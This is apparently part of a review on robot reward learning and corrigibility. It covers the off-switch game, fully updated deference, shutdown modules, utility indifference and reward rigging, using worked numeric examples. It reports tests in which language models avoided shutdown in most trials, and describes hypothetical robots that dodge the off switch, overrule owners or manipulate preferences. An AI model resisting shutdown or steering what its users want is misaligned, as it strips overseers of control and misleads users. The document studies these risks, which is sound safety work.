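Two assumptions are enough to leave safety as the only explanation in the table. If the owner chooses better routes more often than worse ones, they neither love danger nor are indifferent to it. If their reward is a weighted sum of risk and time, they don't value their own behaviour for its own sake. The phone call shows a drawback of the second assumption, which also rules out noise as a reason for the owner's choice.

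Other evidence can help test the assumptions. An engineer can give people a task with a known goal, record how they pursue it and fit a model of their errors. Bobu and colleagues did something like this when they told people which feature to correct. The owner could also tell the robot that it is too loud. Both kinds of evidence rest on further assumptions, the first that people make similar errors when pursuing their own goals and the second that they usually mean what they say. But these are easier to defend than the claim that people always choose well.

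### How far a small error can spread

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve a model of human choice, adding known biases by hand or learning the model from data. Neither is likely to produce a perfect model, so designers need to know how much the remaining errors matter. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this mathematically and concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

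To measure an error, Skalse and Abate needed a distance between reward functions that reflects what a robot would do with them. Before comparing two rewards, they remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as scale and potential shaping. Simply subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward can change the numbers a lot without changing the best policy, while reversing the signs of rewards close to zero hardly changes the numbers but makes the best policy the worst. Their distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when both rewards rank every policy in the same order. A model of human choice tolerates a given error if the inferred reward always stays within a chosen distance of the true reward.

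The drink robot example shows how a small error can become a large one. Suppose a cautious owner, with w = 0.8, usually sends the robot off without thinking and chooses the long route 51% of the time. A slight habit of pointing left, towards the short route, lowers this to 49%. A robot that assumes Boltzmann-type errors doesn't account for habit, so for any positive β it infers that the short route is slightly better. It then always takes the route it infers is better, and the owner loses 6.8 points per trip.

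This is a worst case. If the owner had paid more attention and chosen the long route 90% of the time, the same habit would not have changed the robot's choice. When the model of human choice is exactly right, the Boltzmann formula recovers the correct ranking of policies in the environment where the robot learned. But other kinds of error can also be serious. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, in which a robot's wrong assumptions about a person's available options sometimes had catastrophic results.

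The guarantees also depend on which reward functions the designer allows. With fewer candidates, the robot is less likely to infer the wrong reward, as long as the true one is among them. A short list of features can therefore protect the robot against errors in its model of human choice, but it is also more likely to omit a relevant feature, such as noise.

### Asking about a neglected feature

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but people's demonstrations say too little about it. A person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances, either because they don't care about the laptop or because they can't attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature i its own rationality parameter:

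P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × featureᵢ(path))

If βᵢ is 0, the robot cannot learn feature i's weight θᵢ from the demonstrations. To find such features, the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or did not matter. A language model screens out features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations. It gives these more influence over that feature's weight and less over the other weights.

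Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. Before each set of new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, performed the task as it currently understood it, or named the neglected feature. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test paths.

| What the robot did first | Change in reward |
|---|---|
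| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Performed the task | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, and it came largely from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues gave all demonstrations equal influence, the change after an explanation was −0.017. When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation was useful mainly because it justified that weighting, since the robot had asked people to concentrate on something specific. People who only watched the robot perform often misidentified the problem.

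Having the robot name the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred this, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. In this study the researchers always had the robot name the right feature. They tested its ability to find that feature only in simulation, where asking about the features it detected usually improved the reward faster than asking about random ones.

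### Adding a feature in words

The drink robot couldn't have asked about noise this way, because noise was not on its list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit this list. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance to the laptop as a feature, generalise it to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance to a bowl. The language model writes the code that computes each new feature, and the robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. If the drink robot's owner complained that it was too loud beside the desk, FLEX could add a feature for noise near people who are working. The robot would then no longer have to interpret later pushes away from the desk as being about risk.

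In simulated navigation tests, the starting list had to be corrected in different ways. The table shows the average reward for four of the seven scenarios, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

| Method | Needs an addition | Needs generalising | Needs a removal | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
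| Rewrites the list in a single step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

All these methods used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. A newer model might narrow the gap, especially for the method that rewrites the list in one step.

The advantage of removing and generalising features grew over a series of corrections. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well as the objects on the table changed, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve people who typed their own corrections to a simulated arm felt that FLEX understood their intentions better than the method that only adds features (p = 0.006) and the one that only removes them (p = 0.031).

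The researchers chose the preferences in that study, and most were common sense, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX is less reliable for personal or surprising preferences. An owner with poor sight might want the robot to be loud so that they can hear where it is, and a language model could easily predict the opposite. FLEX also doesn't use what people say to learn how much a feature matters. If someone tells it to stay even further from the laptop, it infers that the laptop matters, which it had already identified, but not that the laptop should have more weight.

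### A short test for a learned reward

After a repair, an owner needs a way to check the result without watching the robot do every job. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for the shortest test that would show whether a robot's reward agrees with a person's. They call a robot aligned to within ε if, from every starting state, its policy scores at most ε below the best possible policy, as measured by the person's reward. Exact alignment means that ε is 0.

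Such a test can be short because it only has to establish that the robot's weights lead to the right choices, not what the exact weights are. Suppose a customer with w = 0.7 wants to check the drink robot in three rooms. The routes are the same as before, except that the risk of the short one varies.

| Risk of the short route | Weight at which the routes tie | Right answer for w = 0.7 | What a right answer shows |
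|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.375 | Long | The robot's w is above 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Long | The robot's w is above 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Short | The robot's w is below 0.75 |

The customer can skip the first room, because a right answer in the second already implies a right answer there. Two questions therefore certify the robot in all three rooms, even though its w could be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.75. With more features, each comparison between a best action and a worse one gives an inequality of the same kind:

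robot's weights · (features after the best action − features after the worse action) > 0

The tester works out these inequalities from the person's reward, discards the redundant ones and can use the rest to test any number of robots. The tester needs only one query if the robot can report its weights, and at most one query per feature if the robot can only report the reward in a given state.

In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues built tests from the preferences of a simulated person. One test classified every robot correctly with six questions, which the software had chosen from 100 that the simulated person had answered. A test built from real people's preferences in a pilot study was right only 72% of the time. They also prove that a two-query test can cover infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward. But each query requires the robot's complete policy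 in a specially designed environment, which is much more than a person could learn from two ordinary questions.

The exact tests assume that the robot always picks the best action by its own reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features it shares with the person. If a tester can only observe individual actions, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state. The assumption about shared features matters more for the drink robot, which could answer every question about risk and time correctly and still drive noisily past the desk. Brown and colleagues suggest that methods like situational confidence could find missing features before the test. Those methods can miss noise when it is correlated with risk, so a tester should also include questions in which the noisier option is not the riskier one.

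A pass applies only to the reward the robot had when it was tested. Suppose the drink robot passes with w = 0.7, and then someone stumbles against it and w rises to 0.8. It will now take the long route in the room where the risk is 2, which is wrong for this customer. If the software can read w, it can check after every update that w is still between 0.6 and 0.75, which takes almost no computation. If the reward is hidden inside a neural network, someone has to ask the test questions again.

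The questions can also go out of date. If the customer's own w falls to 0.5, the right answer in the room with risk 4 changes from long to short. The old test will fail a robot that adapts correctly and pass one that hasn't adapted.

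## Keeping the robot open to correction as it grows confident

Tests can miss a fault in a learned objective, and an objective that passes one day can change the next, so people need to be able to stop a robot that is doing the wrong thing. Researchers call a robot *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A robot whose permanent aim is to serve a person has a reason to allow this, because an attempt to stop it is evidence about what the person wants. But that reason gets weaker as the robot becomes surer that it already knows what the person wants.

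### When waiting for permission pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a single decision by a robot. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off scores 0, and acting scores the action's value to the person, which the robot can only estimate.

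Suppose an office robot is about to throw away a pile of papers. Throwing them away scores 2 points if they are rubbish and −2 if the owner needs them, and the robot's estimated probability that they are rubbish is 0.6. Acting at once has an expected score of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. If the robot waits for the owner's approval and the owner never makes mistakes, the owner will stop it from throwing away needed papers, which raises the expected score to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the owner gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, waiting scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, which is still better than acting at once.

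| Robot's probability that the papers are rubbish | Acts at once | Waits, owner never errs | Waits, owner errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

When the robot is 95% confident that the papers should be thrown away, it does better to throw them away than to ask an owner who is right 80% of the time. With these payoffs, asking is better only while the robot's confidence is lower than the owner's reliability.

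Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting for the person's answer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot has any doubt about whether the action is good or bad. The proof requires the person's answer to depend on the value of the action. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it available.

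Higher stakes make waiting more attractive. If the robot lost 10 points instead of 2 for throwing away needed papers, it would score 1.4 by acting and 1.42 by waiting when it was 95% sure the papers were unneeded. Real people probably take more care when a mistake is serious, which would increase the advantage of waiting. Some people should not have the off switch at all, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car.

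Even a small rate of misleading answers can stop a confident robot from waiting for permission. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that may book a hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure the user would like it. Booking at once scores 40 on average, and waiting for a perfectly reliable answer scores 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, whether because the assistant misheard or the user was dishonest, booking without permission scores higher.

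Neth also distinguishes deferring to an answer from learning what it is. If 2% of answers are misleading, the assistant loses nothing by listening, but it will book the hotel whatever the user says. A robot that always asks may still ignore the answer, so someone judging a robot should check what it does after a "no".

The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify exactly the right reward. Neth points out that when people can err, whether the robot waits depends on its prior, which may be just as hard to get right.

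### Orders and inferred preferences

A robot can sometimes serve people better by overruling them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's reward weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action it estimates is best. They prove that if the person sometimes errs and the robot's model is right, the best robot that infers weights achieves more reward on average than the obedient one.

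The drink robot's cautious owner (w = 0.8) orders the wrong route on about 3% of trips when β = 0.5, and each mistake loses 6.8 points. An obedient robot therefore loses about 0.2 points per trip, while a robot can ignore the mistaken orders once it has learned w. The robot can eventually gain more by disobeying a person who errs more often, but it also takes longer to learn from that person.

If the robot's model lacks a feature, disobedience can do harm instead. Suppose the robot has correctly learned w = 0.2 for the hurried owner, who then orders the long route to avoid noise during a phone call. The robot's model has no feature for noise, and it predicts that a hurried person will order the long route by mistake about 20% of the time. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and drives past the desk. The obedient robot would have taken the quiet route even without a feature for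 noise.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have and could end up worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary at first, but still learned to outperform the obedient robot. According to *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a robot with an incomplete model of preferences can go on choosing wrong actions indefinitely.

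How the robot estimates the weights also affects its early obedience. Milli and colleagues recommend the maximum likelihood estimate, which chooses the weights that best explain the orders and ignores the prior. A robot using this estimate follows its first order whenever any weights would make that order the best choice. A wrong value of β doesn't change the robot's actions, because it only rescales the estimated weights. This holds only if the weights can take any size. The drink robot's two weights must add up to 1, so a wrong β can still mislead it.

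Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period. In their simulations, the robot obeyed its first ten orders and, for each one, checked whether it would have chosen the same action with that order as its only evidence. A robot with adequate features should almost always pass this check, so one that fails too often probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, the check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not hold back the others.

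Like Bobu and colleagues' measure of confidence, the check can detect a missing feature only when no weights in the model explain what people do. It would not help the drink robot, because whichever route a person orders, some set of weights explains the order.

### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the arguments for deference assume the robot's software is correct, when an off switch is partly meant for dealing with faulty software. Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 points to half of all owners and −50 to the other half. The owner can tell the robot which to choose. In 10% of robots, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus in the reward function, so those robots calculate that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 points.

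A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the owner says, because both values it considers possible are better than 1. In 5% of cases, a faulty robot meets an owner who will lose 50 points, which lowers the average score by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average is about −1.

Telling the faulty robot to shut down doesn't help. It is uncertain about the owner's preferences, as the designers intended, but shutting down is a bad idea under every preference it considers, so it can only conclude that the owner gave the wrong order. Carey notes that a mistake in the prior could have the same effect.

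A trial period can also fail to reveal a fault. Suppose a robot's software treats two different actions as the same one and always carries out the worse of the two. While it obeys, it sees people repeatedly choosing what it takes to be a single action and concludes that it predicts them perfectly. After the trial, it keeps doing the worse action, so if the better one was shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to stop.

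Carey assumed a particular mistake and an enormous loss, so the example can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. It shows that a robot's uncertainty protects people only against errors that the uncertainty covers.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a more general objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. The argument for a robot letting people switch it off is that they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But the robot could learn what they know, and then it would no longer have that reason to defer.

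Suppose a gardening robot thinks its owner wants one of two designs and considers them equally likely. The right design is worth 10 points, the wrong one 0, and half of each 5. If the owner switches the robot off and plants the garden by hand, the result is worth 6. Spending a day finding out which design the owner wants lowers the score by 1 point.

| Plan | Expected score by the robot's estimate |
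|---|---|
| Plant one design at random, or half of each | 5 |
| Let the owner switch it off and do the planting | 6 |
| Avoid the off switch, find out which design is wanted, then plant it | 9 |

The last plan gives the robot a reason to stay on, whereas without it the robot would let the owner switch it off. Staying on is good for the owner if they want one of the two designs, since they get 9 points instead of 6. But if the owner wants a vegetable patch, which is not on the robot's list, the robot will gather all the evidence it can and settle on one of the wrong designs. A robot that plans far enough ahead can predict from the start that it will settle on a design, so it may avoid the switch even while it is still uncertain.

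Giving the robot a question about its reward that it can never answer doesn't keep it open to correction. Russell pointed out that once the robot expects no further evidence, it can average over the remaining possibilities and treat the result as a fixed reward. And if people's behaviour reveals nothing about the answer, the robot has no reason to think people would do better without the robot.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on this problem. Russell mainly replies that designers should never give the true reward a probability of zero, so that the robot stays cautious and asks permission for as long as it has relevant doubts. He adds that staying on to observe is itself an action that might do harm, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line, so the robot should propose staying on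 and wait, as in the off-switch game. He also thinks a small error would be tolerable. If a robot's final estimate still gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they are probably much better off than without the robot.

Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops learning when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. By then, its average estimate of what people value might be far off, and nobody has written down a learning rule that reliably prevents this. With such a rule, the robot would serve people well, but it still wouldn't let them switch it off.

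According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that people can't correct. This seems quite possible for a household robot with a short list of features, since the drink robot already has such a model. Adding the true reward to the prior would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward from their mistakes. The robot could give the true reward some probability and still settle on another, like the literal robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game.

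A designer could also limit how confident the robot becomes. Fu and colleagues did this for joystick control by never letting the probability of a goal exceed 0.95. In the office example, that limit would be too high for an owner who errs 20% of the time, because the robot stops waiting at 0.8. A limit of 0.79 would make it wait, but if the papers really are rubbish 95% of the time, waiting earns an average of 1.5 points instead of 1.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. Robots earned the most reward when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and making them less certain than that reduced their reward more when they had more actions to choose from.

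### When the robot has seen something the person hasn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that a robot can have reason to bypass a person who never makes mistakes.

In their example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

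| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. Their best policy is to say no on the old system and yes on the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant then acts without asking half the time, even though both want the same result and neither makes a mistake.

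If the assistant could say which code it had, the person would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the robot can pass on everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, makes the robot defer less often. A designer who wants the robot to wait for approval should therefore have it report everything relevant to the decision, and test whether a shorter report changes when it asks.

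### Making the off switch independent of the reward

Carey prefers a solution in which a small shutdown module, with code that engineers can check thoroughly, overrides the rest of the software. In the sign-error example, the owner could then order the safe action and shut down any robot that started on the risky one. The 90% of robots that work would earn 1 point and the others 0, so the average would be 0.9 instead of a loss.

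The module works only if the robot stays where someone can use it. Suppose the drink robot has learned w = 0.2 and counts any time it spends switched off as part of the trip. The short route normally scores −3.6 and the long one −6.4. If the owner switches the robot off for 10 units of time on half its short-route trips, it loses an average of 5 units per trip, which lowers the short route's average score by 0.8 × 5 = 4, to −7.6. The robot then starts taking the long route, where nobody stops it, because it has learned that stops take time, even though no engineer programmed it to avoid the off switch.

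A large bonus for being switched off would encourage too many shutdowns. In one of Carey's examples, even robots with correct software shut down to collect the bonus, so they do no work. *Utility indifference* instead gives a robot that is stopped exactly the reward it expected from carrying on. The drink robot would get back 8 points for each stop, which would bring the short route's average back to −3.6. It would then have no reason to avoid being stopped, but also no reason to stay within its owner's reach. If a route out of reach were even slightly better in some other way, the robot would take it. Carey therefore wants the robot to have a small incentive to keep its shutdown module working, but leaves open how to provide one that still works when there are errors elsewhere in the software.

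Interruptions can also distort what a robot learns. A robot that people often interrupt in one corridor may come to rate that corridor as a bad place to go. Some learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, avoid this. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that Q-learning values each action as if the robot will always act optimally afterwards, so it ignores the chance of an interruption. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that the mathematical guarantees for such methods cover only particular algorithms, and only in the long run.

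This conflicts with the off-switch game, where the robot should learn from a stop. A designer can have both by separating the two functions. The switch cuts power to the motors whatever the robot believes, and the learning software later treats the press as evidence about the owner's weights. If the software wrongly treats the press as accidental, the robot will still have stopped.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead builds deference into the reward. The robot gets separate scores for waiting for permission, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The task score has fixed limits and the smallest weight. Suppose it ranges from −10 to 10, and the robot scores 50 for waiting and −50 for acting without permission. Bypassing the person can raise the task score by at most 20 but lowers the permission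 score by 100, so the robot waits however confident it is, even if the task score has the wrong sign.

A sign error in the score for waiting would still be disastrous. For small errors, Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation in a single decision is at most a constant times the size of the errors in the learned scores and the planning. But the proof requires a limit on the error in every possible situation, including ones the designers never tested. Waiting alone doesn't guarantee a good result, so Nayebi also assumes that the person will switch the robot off whenever its plan is worse than stopping. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a robot that someone has tampered with will ever resist correction, although an engineer can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

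Other recent proposals also rank safety above the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game. In a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of a lesser good can make up for losing a greater one. Nayebi's weights achieve this for a limited task score. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) suggests making shutdown an AI's main goal, so that a system capable enough to escape control would use that ability to turn itself off. The paper warns that such a system might first create other powerful systems to make sure it stayed off. For a household robot, the proposal has the same drawback as Carey's large bonus.

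Guaranteed deference makes a robot less useful when the robot is right. In the office example, a robot that is correctly 95% sure loses 0.3 points per decision by waiting for an owner who errs 20% of the time, and the owner has to answer every request. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions of this kind reduce performance considerably, and that it is not yet clear that the danger justifies this loss. The danger Thorstad considers is that AI could cause a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects, a claim that requires much stronger evidence than the claim that a robot might ignore its owner.

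On the more modest worry, Thorstad describes tests by Schlatter and colleagues on 13 language models, the kind of software that now writes goals and code for some robots. While the models were solving a series of maths problems, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test of three models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining exactly how to comply. These results suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. A robot's designer can easily write clearer instructions, but a switch that cuts the power will also stop a robot that misunderstands them.

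## Preventing the robot from shaping the preferences it learns

An owner who can stop and correct a robot steers it towards what they want at that moment. The robot may have helped form that preference, because it decides what to offer, when to ask and how to phrase the question. How the designer scores the robot determines whether it also has an incentive to change what its owner wants.

### A warning that pays

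Suppose the drink robot's owner is in a hurry, with w = 0.2. The robot's best option is the short route, which scores −3.6. A cautious owner, with w = 0.8, would be easier to satisfy, because the long route would score −1.6. The robot can make the owner cautious by spending 1 unit of time exaggerating the danger of spills, and then take the long route.

| What the robot does | Score by the weights it ends up inferring | Score by the owner's original weights |
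|---|---|---|
| Takes the short route | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Gives the warning, then takes the long route | −1.8 | −7.2 |

The warning gains the robot 1.8 points if the designer scores the robot by the weights it infers at the end, but doubles the loss if the designer uses the weights the owner started with.

A robot can bias what it learns even if the owner's preferences stay the same. Almost anyone will say yes to "Shall I be careful with this?", and a robot that takes the answer at face value will record a higher w.

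Adding a constant to the reward now matters, though it was harmless when the robot had only one reward function to consider. If every trip for a hurried owner earned 3 extra points, the short route would still be the best one for them, but it would score −0.6. The robot would then have a reason to make cautious owners hurried. It can't learn this constant from people's choices of route, so which way it nudges them can depend on an arbitrary choice by the designer.

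An adapting robot has this incentive when its planner predicts how the robot's weights will change, or when developers train its policy by trial and error and score it by the ratings it receives. In the second case, nobody has to program the nudge, because training keeps whatever raises the score. The robot arm that learned from pushes did not have this incentive, because it planned as if its latest weights would never change and so could not plan to gain by changing them.

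### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would rule out this kind of steering. In its example, a child adopts the career recommended by the first parent they ask. Banking is easy to succeed at and worth 10 points to someone who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 point to someone who wants to be a doctor.

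A learning process is *unriggable* if the learner's actions can't change the reward function it ends up with on average, across all possible outcomes. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't alter, so learning means discovering those facts. The child's process can be both, unriggable only, or neither, depending on the parents.

| What the parents would say | Type of process | Reason |
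|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | Uninfluenceable, so also unriggable | Both parents reveal the same fact |
| Either career, independently of each other | Unriggable but influenceable | Both parents have the same odds of saying "banker", but if they disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the career |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the child knows it | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing a parent |

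Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The program still swaps the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

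They also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one with the same average results if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The matching process can be strange, however. For the parents who answer independently, it sometimes gives the child one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

A riggable process can make the learner act against every reward it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's score by 1 point, whichever career the child ends up wanting. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields 1.

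Armstrong and colleagues tested the example on a small grid, where a simulated robot could walk to either parent, some money or a stethoscope. The robot lost 0.1 points for each step. They compared a standard learner with a "counterfactual" one, whose reward depends on what the mother would say if the robot followed a default plan of walking straight to her.

| What the parents would say | Standard learner, by its own reckoning | Standard learner, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
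|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either, but always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard learner could predict what the mother would say but still walked over to hear it, because only her spoken answer could change its reward. In the second, it could predict that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them and took the money while its reward was still undecided. The comparison favours the counterfactual learner because the researchers defined the mother's answer as the right one, but avoiding the parents to take the money would be bad behaviour by almost any definition.

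The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. It amounts to telling a robot to maximise the reward someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the robot on. The robot can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what the person would have written.

The drawback is that the designer has to settle a great deal in advance, including the default plan and what counts as "asking" or "a parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so preventing rigging conflicts with keeping a robot open to correction. If the drink robot used the weights its owner would have stated before it arrived, neither a warning nor the owner's second thoughts after a month of living with it could change them.

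### A fixed hidden reward, and a moving one

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem in theory. In the version that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use, as in the original, the person's goal is drawn at random once at the start, and the robot cannot change it. The goal is a fact about the world, so learning it is uninfluenceable. The robot no longer gains by warning about spills. It knows that it gave the warning, and an accurate model of people predicts that even a hurried owner may then ask for the long route. The request is therefore weak evidence about w, and the long route still scores −6.4 if the owner's real w is 0.2.

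Such a robot also cannot expect to shift its own belief in a chosen direction. In the earlier example at β = 0.5, a push raised the belief in "cautious" from 0.2 to 0.55. But the robot expected a push only 35% of the time, and no push would have lowered the belief to 0.01. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 0.2.

This protection fails if the warning actually makes the owner cautious. The owner then has one reward function before the warning and another after it, and the aim of serving "the person's reward" doesn't determine which one the robot should serve. If the designer scores each moment by the owner's preferences at that moment, the warning and the long route together score −2.4, which is higher than −3.6. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows for changing preferences, but its guarantee assumes that they don't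 change in response to the players' actions.

Some influence is welcome. The tea-serving robot that Chan and colleagues studied changed what people knew about the teas, which helped them find the one they liked best. A designer who forbids all influence would also prevent this kind of help.

### Which version of the person should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example of the difficulty. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food.

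Carroll and colleagues model the person's reward function as part of the situation, so each action can change both the world and how the person judges it. They measure influence by comparing the person's preferences with what they would have been if the system had done nothing. If no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which of those reward functions should count. They compare eight ways of making that decision.

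| Which preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person holds at each moment | Rewards moving people to preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Those they hold at the end | Ignores all their earlier objections to being changed |
| Those they held at the start | Locks them in, and can still push people to change |
| Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still influence them |
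| Those they hold at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Those they hold now, looking one step ahead | Permits influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designer singles out | The designer must know which set is right, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| All that they could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Often permits only doing nothing |

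The third answer, which corresponds roughly to learning a reward beforehand and keeping it fixed, has a less obvious weakness. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his starting preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this loses him 10 points per step by the preferences he then has.

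Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help either. In another example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It loses 100 points on the first step, judged by Bob's original preferences, and gains 100 on each later step, judged by his new ones, so influencing him raises its total only if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that plans further ahead avoids clickbait, though, because clickbait gains attention at once but loses the user's trust later.

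The last answer in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which also rules out a plan if another is at least as good under every set of preferences and better under at least one. Suppose going without the drink scores −10 whether the owner is hurried or cautious. Both routes score higher than that under either set of weights, so the robot may help. The proposal rules out the warning because the long route scores higher without it under both sets. But it does not determine which route the robot should take.

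Suppose the owner can easily fetch the drink, so that going without the robot scores only −4. The short route scores −3.6 by the hurried weights and −8.4 by the cautious ones, while the long route scores −6.4 by the hurried weights. Neither route passes, so the robot stays where it is. A hurried owner then loses some useful help because the short route fails by the cautious weights, which the owner might adopt only because of the robot's influence.

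Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe turning someone into a conspiracy theorist and helping someone enjoy exercise, even though the two can call for opposite verdicts. The model assumes that the designer already knows every reward function and how each action would change them, so better preference learning would not settle which influence is legitimate.

### What language models learned from ratings

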